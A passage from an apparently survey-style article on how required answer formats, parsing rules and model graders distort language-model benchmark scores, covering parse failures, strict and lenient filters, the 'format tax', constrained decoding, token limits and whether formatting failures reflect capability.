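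Counting badly formatted replies would have understated the problem. Before the clean-up, 92.9% of Claude's replies (13 of 14 tasks) already had the expected line format. Repairing the one remaining task could add at most about 8 points to the share of exact matches, but that share rose by 15.3 points, so the clean-up must also have repaired answers in replies that already had the expected format.

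### Parse failures by model and test

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses on a larger scale, with 36 open models and 15 tests. The prompt told models to end with "Final answer:" followed by their answer, and a regular expression extracted whatever came after those words. The models could reason first, but each reply was limited to 2,048 tokens. The table shows the percentage of replies in which the regular expression found no answer, for a few of the models on three multiple-choice tests. ARC-Easy has simple science questions, and the other two are much harder.

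| Model | ARC-Easy | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.0 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.1 | 12.3 | 21.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.0 | 17.4 | 51.1 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 98.7 | 69.9 | 83.0 |

EuroLLM 1.7B almost never wrote the required last line, even for easy questions. OLMo 3 32B always wrote it on ARC-Easy, so it could follow the instruction, but it left the line out of half its GPQA replies. A likely explanation is that some replies hit the token limit before reaching the last line, because harder questions lead to longer reasoning.

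Many parse failures may not hide a right answer, because the model may not have finished its reply. To measure how many points models lost to these failures, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a large model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, mark every reply right or wrong. Eleven people checked a sample of 3,212 marks and agreed with 97.5% of them. The researchers could then divide each model's loss into points lost because the scoring program found no answer and points lost because it found an answer but wrongly rejected it. Their figures are averages over all the tests of one kind.

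| Model | Kind of test | Lost to parse failures | Lost in matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | Mathematics | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Mathematics | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | Multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Multiple choice | 0.9 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Finding answers in a text | 0.0 | 28.7 |

In mathematics, the program found no answer in more than 60% of Llama 3 70B's replies, which lowered the model's score by 29 points. Nearly half of those replies must have been right. For Qwen3 32B, the failure rate was about 20% but the score fell by only 2.6 points, so most of the replies without a readable answer would have been wrong anyway. We can't work out how far a score is off from the parse failure rate alone.

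A format-error rate near zero doesn't guarantee that right answers are counted either, as the last three rows show. Qwen3 32B nearly always wrote the required line in multiple-choice tests, but it lost 23.3 points in matching and fell about 18 places among the 36 models. The prompt asked for only the letter of the right option, and the program required everything after the colon to match exactly, so a line such as "Final answer: B) Paris" would fail even if B was right. In the tests where models had to find an answer in a text, Gemma 3 27B followed the format every time, but its answers were often too wordy to match the reference.

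Valid formatting can also hide a wrong answer. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from texts as JSON. The output was nearly always valid, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right.

### When a lenient rule reads the wrong number

A looser rule, such as taking the last number in the reply, can recover right answers that a strict rule misses, but it can also pick the wrong number. It gives the right result for Example B. If the model had added "Confidence: 95%" after `\boxed{71}`, however, the rule would have taken 95 as the answer.

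This happened in a study that was mainly about speed. Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki (2026), in *vSkipper*, worked with a version of Llama 3 8B that skips some of its layers to save computation, and they wanted to know how much accuracy this costs. They used GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and lm-eval, a widely used program for running such tests. It offers two ways to extract a GSM8K answer, which it calls filters:

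- The strict filter looks for four number signs followed by a number, as in "#### 594".
- The flexible filter takes the last number in the reply.

The modified model was 5.53 points worse than the original under the flexible filter but 5.31 points better under the strict filter, although both filters scored the same replies. The choice of filter changed the estimate by almost 11 points and determined whether the modification appeared to do harm.

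Each filter had made mistakes mainly on one of the two models. The table shows how many of the 1,319 replies were affected.

| | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter found no usable answer | 271 (20.5%) | 121 (9.2%) |
| Flexible filter took the wrong number | 0 | 38 (2.9%) |

The original model often wrote answers the strict filter could not handle, such as "#### $21" with a dollar sign. This lowered its score and made the modified model look better by comparison. The modified model sometimes added a line like "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, and the flexible filter took 95 as the answer. The original model never added such a line.

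Da and colleagues combined the filters into a single rule and applied it to both models:

1. If the strict filter finds an answer, use it.
2. Otherwise, use the last number in the reply.

By this measure, the modified model was 3.26 points worse than the original, which is between the two earlier estimates. The rule works because the two kinds of failure did not overlap. Whenever the modified model added a confidence line, it had also written the number signs, so the strict filter found the right number. In at most 0.61% of replies, the strict filter misread an answer that the flexible filter would have read correctly.

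The combined rule isn't safe for every model. A reply that ends with "The answer is 594. Confidence: 95%" has no number signs and would still count as 95. Da and colleagues knew their rule was adequate because they had looked at the replies for which the filters gave different results.

### Letting a model find the answer

A language model can recognise an answer in many more forms than a list of rules can cover. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches in an appendix, scoring GSM8K replies from six models first with a regular expression and then with Claude 3 Haiku as the extractor.

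| Model | Regular expression | Claude 3 Haiku | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.5% | 86.0% | 3.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.4% | 85.8% | 18.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.9% | 55.7% | 8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.7% | 75.5% | 31.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.8% | 69.3% | 43.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 10.4% | 52.4% | 42.0 |

The regular expression accepted only digits directly after "The final answer is". It would have matched nothing in "The final answer is $460", and only the 1 in "The final answer is 1,200". Gemma 2 lost 3.5 points under this rule, while Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 43.5. Llama 3 8B ranked third with the regular expression and fifth with the model.

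These figures depend on Claude 3 Haiku extracting the answers correctly. Tam and colleagues had people extract the answers from 300 replies, including 100 from GSM8K, but compared them with GPT-4 Turbo's extractions rather than Claude 3 Haiku's. GPT-4 Turbo's extractions matched people's on all 100 GSM8K replies and on 97.7% of the 300. Claude 3 Haiku's extractions had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 with GPT-4 Turbo's. This agreement is high but not perfect, so the check supports the general picture more than the exact scores.

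Another risk of using a model to extract answers is that, unlike a regular expression, it might solve the problem itself and report the right number when the reply contains a wrong one.

### Does the wording of the prompt matter less than it seemed?

Researchers have often found that small changes to a prompt, such as labelling the options with numbers instead of letters, lead to very different scores, and they have usually taken this as a weakness of the models. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (September 2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues suspected that the scoring caused much of this variation. They ran seven models on six tests, using 12 prompt templates per test that varied the wording, the option labels and the way of asking for the answer, but not the question itself. Where possible, they scored each test both with its customary method and with a model grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given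 the question, the reference answer and the model's reply.

The difference was most striking for Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions than ARC-Easy. The standard deviation of its accuracy over the 12 templates was 28 percentage points with the usual method and 0.5 points with the grader.

The ranking of models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of templates, where 1 means identical rankings. On ARC-Challenge, the average for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.8, so an average of 0.92 would result if about two in five pairs of templates differed by one such swap and the rest agreed completely.

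However, the customary method for ARC-Challenge was log-likelihood scoring, not a text rule that missed right answers. In log-likelihood scoring, the model writes no reply. The program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. So the comparison changes two things at once, because the model now writes a free reply and the grader marks it. Letting the model write its answer can make a large difference by itself. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 36 models averaged 46.3% accuracy on ARC-Challenge with log-likelihood scoring and 76.2% when they wrote their answers.

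The mathematics test MATH is a fairer comparison for answer extraction, because both methods use written replies. The usual program simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent. The average rank correlation was 0.96 with either the program or the grader, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a well-designed rule can be as stable as a grader. On NarrativeQA, where the usual method counts the words that a reply shares with the reference, the grader made the ranking clearly more stable.

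The grader didn't make every ranking stable either. On GPQA, the correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

To check the grader, Hua and colleagues had people mark 600 replies for each of the six tests, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. The replies for each test came from a single model, which was Gemma 2 for the multiple-choice tests and GPT-4.1-mini for the others. They report that people's majority verdicts closely matched the grader's. Replacing the grader with GPT-4o-mini barely changed the ARC-Challenge results.

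Much of the variation in scores was a scoring artefact, but the human marks show that individual answers still depended on the prompt. The share of questions that got the same verdict under all 12 templates was 86% on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA. For nearly half of the GPQA questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. These changes can cancel out in the average, as they mostly did when Senthil Kumar switched thinking on and off.

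### How often rules and graders are wrong

A program that marks answers can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). The figures in the next two paragraphs come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, which collects them from other studies.

When rule-based programs misgrade an answer, the error is usually a false negative, meaning they reject a right answer. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected 7 to 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, where answers are less uniform, they rejected 42 to 65%. Another study found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected replies were right. This is compatible with the 7 to 14% figure because it is a share of rejections, not of right answers. If a model answers 86% of questions correctly and the program rejects a tenth of those answers, the rejected right answers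 make up about 38% of all rejections.

A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of checker. One audit tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewritten answers and the most lenient 95.2%. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9%. The audit also found that one checker always wrongly accepts an answer that is off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or more, possibly because of a tolerance for rounding.

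Model graders tend to err in the other direction. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, according to a study in the survey. A model grader rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is p, its expected score is:

measured accuracy = p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate

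The table applies this to a weak and a strong model.

| | True accuracy 20% | True accuracy 80% | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 17.9% | 71.7% | 53.8 points |
| Model grader | 43.6% | 73.8% | 30.1 points |

The grader's score for the strong model is slightly closer to the truth, but it more than doubles the weak model's score and halves the true gap between them. False negatives mainly hurt good models, which have more right answers that can be marked wrong, while false positives mainly help bad ones. The calculation assumes that scoring errors are equally likely for every model, but in the cases above they weren't, which is why the rankings changed.

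Not every grader has a false positive rate near 33.6%. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared several graders with a set of reference marks, and agreement on MATH depended heavily on the size of the grading model. Qwen3 14B agreed with the marks for 93.6% of replies, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B for only 58.7%. The rule-based program agreed for 73.3% of replies on MATH and 94.4% on GSM8K, where nearly all answers are plain numbers.

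Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained a model with only 210 million parameters to judge whether an answer matches a reference, and it reached 93.7% on MATH. They also tried using it only when the regular expression found no answer, which took less compute but corrected far fewer scoring errors. On multiple-choice tests, this fallback raised agreement with the reference marks from 88.8% to 90.5%, compared with 97.7% when the small model judged every reply. The fallback never ran on a reply like "Final answer: B) Paris", because the program had found an answer there and marked it wrong.

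## Whether requiring a format makes reasoning worse

Better extraction can only recover an answer that the model has reached. If a required format makes the model reason less, or less well, the right answer may be nowhere in the reply, and even a perfect grader would mark it wrong. The format cost is the accuracy lost in this way:

format cost = accuracy with free-form replies − accuracy with the required format

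Several papers use the term "format tax" for a decline in reasoning caused by requiring a format. A fair measurement has to exclude parse failures, since otherwise a reply like Example B, which gives the right answer in the wrong notation, would count as bad reasoning.

Example B also illustrates how a format might cause real errors. The model found 11 # 5 by working through the steps. If the prompt had required JSON with the field "answer" before the field "reason", the model would have had to give a number before writing any steps.

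### The claim and two replies

The claim that formats harm reasoning goes back mainly to *Let Me Speak Freely?*, in which Tam and colleagues compared free-form replies with three kinds of structured output:

- The prompt asks for JSON, XML or YAML, which are all text formats for data.
- JSON mode, a setting offered by model providers, makes the output valid JSON.
- The model answers freely and then converts its answer in a second step.

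Stricter methods generally did worse on reasoning tasks, and JSON mode was usually the worst. Converting a free-form answer to the required format afterwards hardly lowered performance. But on classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as free-form replies or better, so even this paper doesn't show that requiring a format always hurts performance.

Some of the loss came from answering before reasoning. In the Last Letter task, where the model has to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every reply.

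Parse failures can't explain all the losses. When the prompt asked for JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.7% on GSM8K's school math problems. When the prompt also specified a schema, which sets the required fields, it scored 49.3%, although only 0.13% of its JSON replies had parse errors. For Claude 3 Haiku, the schema lowered the score from 87.0% to 23.4%, but 60% of its JSON replies had parse errors, so much of that drop may come from parse failures rather than worse reasoning.

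Kurt replied in November 2024 with *Say What You Mean*, a post on the blog of .txt, a company that develops software for structured output. Kurt mainly objected that the prompts did not match. One of the JSON-mode prompts included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, specify any fields or mention JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with an enforced structure than without one on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on a task about tracking swapped objects.

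The company has an obvious interest in this result, and four points on Last Letter are only six questions out of 150. The objection to the prompt is still sound. But on Last Letter, Kurt asked for JSON in both conditions and enforced it in only one, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much asking for JSON hurts accuracy.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of asking for a format. They had GPT-4o respond to eight tasks in free form, JSON, XML and YAML, and every prompt asked for the reasoning before the answer. They report no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

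That sounds more conclusive than it is. The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of a task and a format, each judged at two levels of statistical significance. The five exceptions come from three pairs:

| Task and format | Free-form | With the format |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking swapped objects, JSON | 99.2% | 96.5% |
| Last Letter, YAML | 94.0% | 97.7% |
| Predicting whether code compiles, YAML | 83.1% | 79.1% |

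One of the three effects is a gain. In the other 21 pairs, "no causal effect" means that the difference was not statistically significant, which doesn't show that there was no effect. One task has only 40 questions, and a rise from 25% to 33% with JSON did not count as an effect. GPT-4o also scored about 94% or more on three of the tasks, which left little room to see whether a format helped. The study is good evidence against a large, general drop in GPT-4o's reasoning performance, but it can't rule out smaller drops or drops on harder problems.

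### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A format can affect reasoning through the request in the prompt or through the software that enforces it. The usual method of enforcement is constrained decoding. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The software rules out the tokens that would make the output invalid and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1:

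new probability of a permitted token = old probability / Z

Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens. Suppose a reply must be JSON, and the model would begin with "Sure" 60% of the time, with an opening brace 30% of the time and with a code fence 10% of the time. Only the brace is permitted, so Z is 0.3 and the brace's probability rises to 1.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that this cannot make a final answer less accurate under certain conditions. The reasoning must already be fixed, and the format must permit the right answer. If the answer has T tokens, then:

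new probability of the right answer = old probability / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

No Z is greater than 1, so the probability can only rise or stay the same. If it was 60% and the product of the Zs is 0.8, it rises to 75%. But the proof counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, so some of this gain comes only from easier extraction. The proof also doesn't apply when the reasoning itself is inside the JSON, because enforcement can then change the steps.

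In their experiments, enforcement matched or beat free generation when the prompt and the format were the same. But the software often also used information about the answer beyond its format, such as that it had exactly four letters in Last Letter. Accuracy also depended on where the model reasoned. Qwen3.5-9B scored 91.6% on Last Letter when it reasoned freely and the software enforced only the final JSON, compared with an average of 77% when it reasoned inside the JSON, though this varied widely between prompts.

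In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately for JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, using tests of mathematics, science and logic. When they could not parse a reply, they searched it for the answer. The table gives their averages for six open models.

| Condition | Replies in a valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
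| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Requesting a format in the prompt lowered scores by an average of 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6, so Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the prompt. Enforcement had a larger effect in some cases. For mathematics in JSON, it raised the loss from 6.8 to 12.7 points for Qwen3 32B and from 11.9 to 22.8 points for SmolLM3 3B.

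Other work also finds that enforcement can do harm. A chapter of Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) is titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". In *STAGE* (2026), a test of turning texts into JSON, enforcement raised by three points the share of Qwen3-4B's outputs that fit the schema, but lowered by four points the share that matched the reference exactly. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found that constrained decoding often helps base models but often makes instruction-tuned models worse on generation tasks. How much harm comes from requesting a format and how much from enforcing it seems to depend on the model and the task.

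Requesting a format could make reasoning worse by shortening it. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-form ones, and right answers were most likely to turn wrong when the length changed a lot in either direction, though this is only a correlation. About 24% of the right free-form answers turned wrong when the prompt requested a format, but the net loss was only 4.2 points, so many wrong answers must have turned right.

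Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, however, did slightly better on average when asked for a format. For the open models, answering freely and then reformatting in a second call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. Turning on thinking improved results in 43 but worsened them in 11.

### A control for longer prompts

Fan (June 2026) reported much larger losses in *Capacity, Not Format*, which tested four models on 100 problems from each test. The large losses came on MATH-Hard. On GSM8K, whose problems are much easier, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points.

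Fan's JSON prompt is long. It tells the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe an approach, name possible pitfalls and verify every step, all in separate fields. A model might do worse simply because of these extra demands, so Fan wrote a second prompt that asks for the same information in ordinary prose. The difference between the two shows the effect of the format itself. These are averages of three runs on MATH-Hard:

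| Model | "Think step by step" | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet was unaffected, while Haiku lost 36.2 points and GPT-4o-mini lost 28.0. The two weaker models each lost about eight points with the detailed prose prompt, so the extra demands explain only part of their losses.

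Fan's explanation is that a strong model has the spare capacity to solve a problem and fill in a form at the same time, while a model near its limit does not. This is plausible but loosely defined, since Haiku and Sonnet solved about the same share of problems in free form. Fan points to efficiency instead. On problems that both models solved, Sonnet's median reply had 94 tokens and Haiku's had 665.

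JSON syntax alone did little harm. With a schema of two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% in free form in the same experiment, and GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3%, compared with 59.0%. This probably explains why Haiku's scores did not fall in Lee and colleagues' tests, which also used simple schemas. When the schema had only an answer field, GPT-4o's score fell from 56.3% to 17.0%, because the schema left no room for reasoning.

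Fan also had the models solve each problem freely and then convert the solution to JSON in the same reply. This recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. But the JSON in this experiment had only three main fields, so the shorter schema may explain part of the recovery.

The result for Sonnet is less reliable than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original run. Its other scores stayed stable, and Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. The evidence that the strongest models lose accuracy is also weak. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, but this is a net difference of 7 problems out of 133 and is not statistically significant.

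### When the reply runs out of tokens

Most of Haiku's loss came from the limit on the length of its replies. Fan had set it at 2,048 tokens, and the long schema often made Haiku reach it before finishing. No free-form reply did. Fan then raised the limit:

| Token limit | JSON replies cut off | Haiku's accuracy with JSON |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

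At the highest limit, Haiku scored only 4.7 points lower than it did in free-form, and slightly higher than it did with the detailed prose prompt. So there is little evidence that JSON itself made Haiku reason worse. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising the limit only changed its score from 34% to 36%.

Half of Haiku's JSON replies were incomplete, but Fan reports no parse failures because the program took the last number in any reply whose JSON it could not read. In an unfinished solution, that number is often an intermediate result, and 45 of the 49 replies that were cut off counted as wrong. A parse failure rate of zero therefore doesn't rule out truncation.

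Free-form replies can run out of tokens too. In an experiment by Verma, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.2% with 1,024. The lower limit cut off 59% of the replies. A format adds to the problem if it makes replies longer. *TruncProof* (2026) describes models that wasted tokens on whitespace to make their JSON readable and hit the limit before closing it. Its method steers the model to finish valid JSON in time, but doesn't ensure the content is right.

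### What each interface guarantees

Ordinary constrained decoding can't guarantee a complete reply either, since the model may reach the token limit partway through a valid output. The guarantees in this table hold only if the model finishes its reply.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing | Shorter or worse reasoning |
| JSON mode | Valid JSON, but no particular fields | The answer may come before the reasoning |
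| Enforced schema | The required fields and types of value | The model may fill a field with something useless |
| Forced function call | A call to the chosen function | There may be no room to reason first |

Sources disagree even on whether JSON mode guarantees the format. Tam and colleagues assume that it uses constrained decoding, while Kurt describes it as a result of fine-tuning that carries no strict guarantee.

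Fan tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 MATH-Hard problems. The model scored 60% in free form, 51% in JSON mode and 34% with the long schema in the prompt. When it was forced to make a function call, it scored 10%, because it sent the function's arguments without writing out any reasoning first. When it could choose whether to call the function, which is the default, it did so for only 8 problems and scored 57%.

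Enforcing a schema can also produce valid output that contains no answer. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics test, GPT-5.4-nano's score fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML, but by less than three when the model was only asked for XML. Under enforcement, it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". With enforced JSON, the same model did slightly better than in free form, perhaps because its developers had trained it mainly on JSON.

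Enforcing a format can also help some models and hurt others. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), which tested how well models produce structured data, enforcement raised one weak model's score from 0% to 75% but lowered Hermes-4-405B's first-attempt score from 92.5% to 35.0%. According to Fan, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that strict enforcement made every output valid but lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points.

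Interfaces can avoid much of this problem by not enforcing the format while the model reasons. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then enforces the format. This takes one call, whereas reformatting in a separate step takes two.

### Model, token limit or interface

Haiku lost 36.2 points in Fan's test, and raising the token limit restored 31.5 of them. Haiku lost those 31.5 points because its replies needed more space, so they don't measure whether it can solve the problems or write JSON. GPT-4o-mini's score collapsed when it was forced to call a function, mainly because of the interface, since it did almost as well as in free form when it could decide whether to make a call.

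The 28 points that GPT-4o-mini lost with the long schema are different, because the model had enough tokens and fields in which to reason and still made more mistakes. This loss reflects how the model performed with that particular prompt, which asked for much more than a format. With the two-field schema, the model lost less than a point. The clearest case of a format alone lowering scores is Lee and colleagues' test, in which open models lost an average of 4.2 points when the prompt merely requested a format.

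## Whether a formatting failure is a failure of capability

The model in Example B scored zero, although it correctly worked out that 11 # 5 is 71. Evaluators disagree about what such a zero means. Some count every formatting failure against the model, because users and their software depend on exact formats. Others treat the lost points as a scoring artefact when the test is meant to measure something else, such as mathematics. Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities often consider how easy a failure would be to fix, and fix the easy ones before scoring.

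### Competence, performance and construct validity

Noam Chomsky made the distinction between competence and performance famous in the study of language. According to *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, competence is roughly what someone can do under good conditions, and performance is what they do when outside factors interfere. For example, someone sitting behind a pillar may be unable to read a sign but still know how to read. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* credits Firestone with applying the distinction to comparisons between people and machines, where a low score can result from how researchers administer a task.

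In these terms, the model in Example B was competent at the problem but performed badly on the test. The distinction is harder to apply to models in general, because there is no fixed standard for good conditions. A model can do more with solved examples, a calculator and ten attempts than with only the question. Evaluators have to decide which of these aids they can allow and still measure the model's own ability.

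Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the ability a test is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. It divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. A low score is good evidence of weak reasoning only if little else could have lowered it.

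A required format could affect a benchmark score independently of the capability being tested. In the review, 21.1% of benchmarks required a structured format such as JSON for at least some answers, and 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity.

### Counting the failure against the model

The case for counting formatting failures is clearest when the test measures finished work. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task on their own, on 77 everyday jobs such as planning a trip or comparing products. The agent receives the user's request first and the structured format for submitting the result later. A model grader scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, but every part gets 0 if the output breaks the required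 format.

Huang and colleagues treat timeouts and crashes as technical accidents and repeat the run until one finishes. When a run finishes but the output is missing or malformed, they keep the score of zero because they regard it as a failure of the task. In one such case, Qwen3.7-Plus delivered a file about a venture-capital portfolio without a required field. A person might hardly notice the gap, but a program that needs the field would have to stop.

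In *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200*, Potanin (2026) asked several open coding models for an app in which users log in and count the kangaroos they see each day. The models worked through Aider, a coding tool that expects a line containing only the file name, followed by a code block with the file's contents. DeepSeek-V3.2 put "Let's start with App.js:" and a stray end-of-reasoning marker before the file name on that line. Aider treated the whole line as a file path and saved the app's main file in the wrong place, so the app could not start.

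This is almost the same mistake as in Example A. "Sure, here it is:" and "Let's start with App.js:" are both harmless to a person, but the second broke a program.

One objection to scoring a formatting failure as zero is that a run with thorough research and one missing field scores the same as a run that delivered nothing, so the score is a poor guide to how well the agent researches. The file-name incident depended as much on the tool as on the model. Potanin recommends that any tool that creates files from model output first strip stray reasoning markers and introductory text. The server setup may also have contributed, since Potanin ran a compressed version of DeepSeek-V3.2.

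Defenders of the score can reply that it is meant to measure usable results. The format was part of the task, and an agent that can run code can check its own file before submitting it. Huang and colleagues also report what caused each loss of points, so readers can separate points lost to formatting from points lost to research.

Their figures show that the dispute matters little for the best models in this test. They compared four high-scoring configurations, each a model in a particular agent program, with six low-cost ones:

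| Group | Runs | Runs that broke the format | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 308 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Low-cost | 462 | 33 | 7.1% |

The frontier models lost most of their points for reasons other than formatting. They fell short of full marks on 57% of the scored parts, often because a claim went further than the web page cited for it. Even for the low-cost group, fixing the format would change the pass rate only slightly. Those configurations passed 92 of 462 runs. If the 33 badly formatted runs had passed as often as the others, there would have been about seven more passes, a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

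The gap between the groups comes only partly from the models. Three of the six low-cost configurations used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in different agent programs, and its overall pass rate ranged from 13.0% to 22.1%. The frontier group's low rate was also measured on a format that the agent receives explicitly and can check with code. Without such help, strong models can still lose many points for layout, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on the linguistics olympiad problems.

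### When the test is about something else

Hugging Face changed its mind about whether a formatting failure is a failure of capability. In September 2024, SandInTheDunes asked in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* why the Open LLM Leaderboard had given the model such a low mathematics score. The leaderboard team replied that the model had not copied the layout of the solved examples in the prompt. It defended the penalty by saying that users need models to follow examples, such as those showing how to write out their data. It added that requiring models to copy the layout exposed those that had overfitted to one format, which can make them useless for some tasks.

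SandInTheDunes objected that the model had given a good answer, and that this is what counts for real users. Both sides appealed to users but had different ones in mind. How the solution ends won't matter to a student who reads it, but it will matter to a company that feeds thousands of answers into a database.

The next month, the team replied to ChuckMcSneed that models with too much instruction tuning, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, were losing the ability to learn a format from examples. This suggests the strict rule was useful, because it had detected a real weakness. But in February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the rule with a more lenient program.

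Developmental psychology provides an argument for the later decision. A child may fail a test of understanding because the question is confusing or the answer requires remembering several things at once. Psychologists call such extra difficulties task demands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether task demands affect language models in the same way.

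They gave 13 open base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the same kind of problem in an easier and a harder form. In the easier form of the grammar test, they measured whether the model gave a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the harder form, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical, with 1 or 2 as the answer. They made similar comparisons for predicting words, continuing number patterns and solving trick questions.

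The more demanding form generally produced lower scores, and the loss tended to be greater for smaller models. This relation with size was statistically significant for every ability except trick questions, three of the four. When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten stages of its training, abilities also appeared earlier with the less demanding form. A format requirement could therefore exaggerate the difference between a small and a large model, even if both receive the same prompt. Fan's long JSON schema, which hurt Claude Haiku 4.5 but not Sonnet 4.6, fits this pattern.

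Hu and Frank argue that a test with fewer such demands is purer, but not necessarily more lenient. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, whereas putting the same sums into a story adds a demand on reading. By this reasoning, accepting `\boxed{71}` doesn't make the mathematics in Example B any easier.

Hu and Frank's experiments don't involve formatting constraints as such, and none of their models had instruction tuning. It can also be hard to tell which form of a test is less demanding. Hu and Frank's models did better when the test compared the probabilities of given options, but the 36 models tested by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did much better on science questions when they wrote out their answers.

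Hugging Face's own 2024 argument is still the best objection to ignoring format. Learning a layout from examples is a useful skill, and a lenient scoring program doesn't detect when a model lacks it. Some abilities also include formatting by definition. Bean and colleagues mention a benchmark of "agentic capabilities" that treats structured output as one component, so a model that can't produce it lacks part of that ability.

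Following a format is a useful skill, so it deserves its own test. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of an ability separately. If a benchmark needs a strict format, they advise testing that skill independently and allowing retries, so that a formatting problem doesn't look like a failure at the task. They also recommend checking the program or model that extracts the answers. A leaderboard could then show both that a model solves hard problems and that it ignores the layout of examples, which was not possible under the old rule.

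### Repairing what is easy to fix

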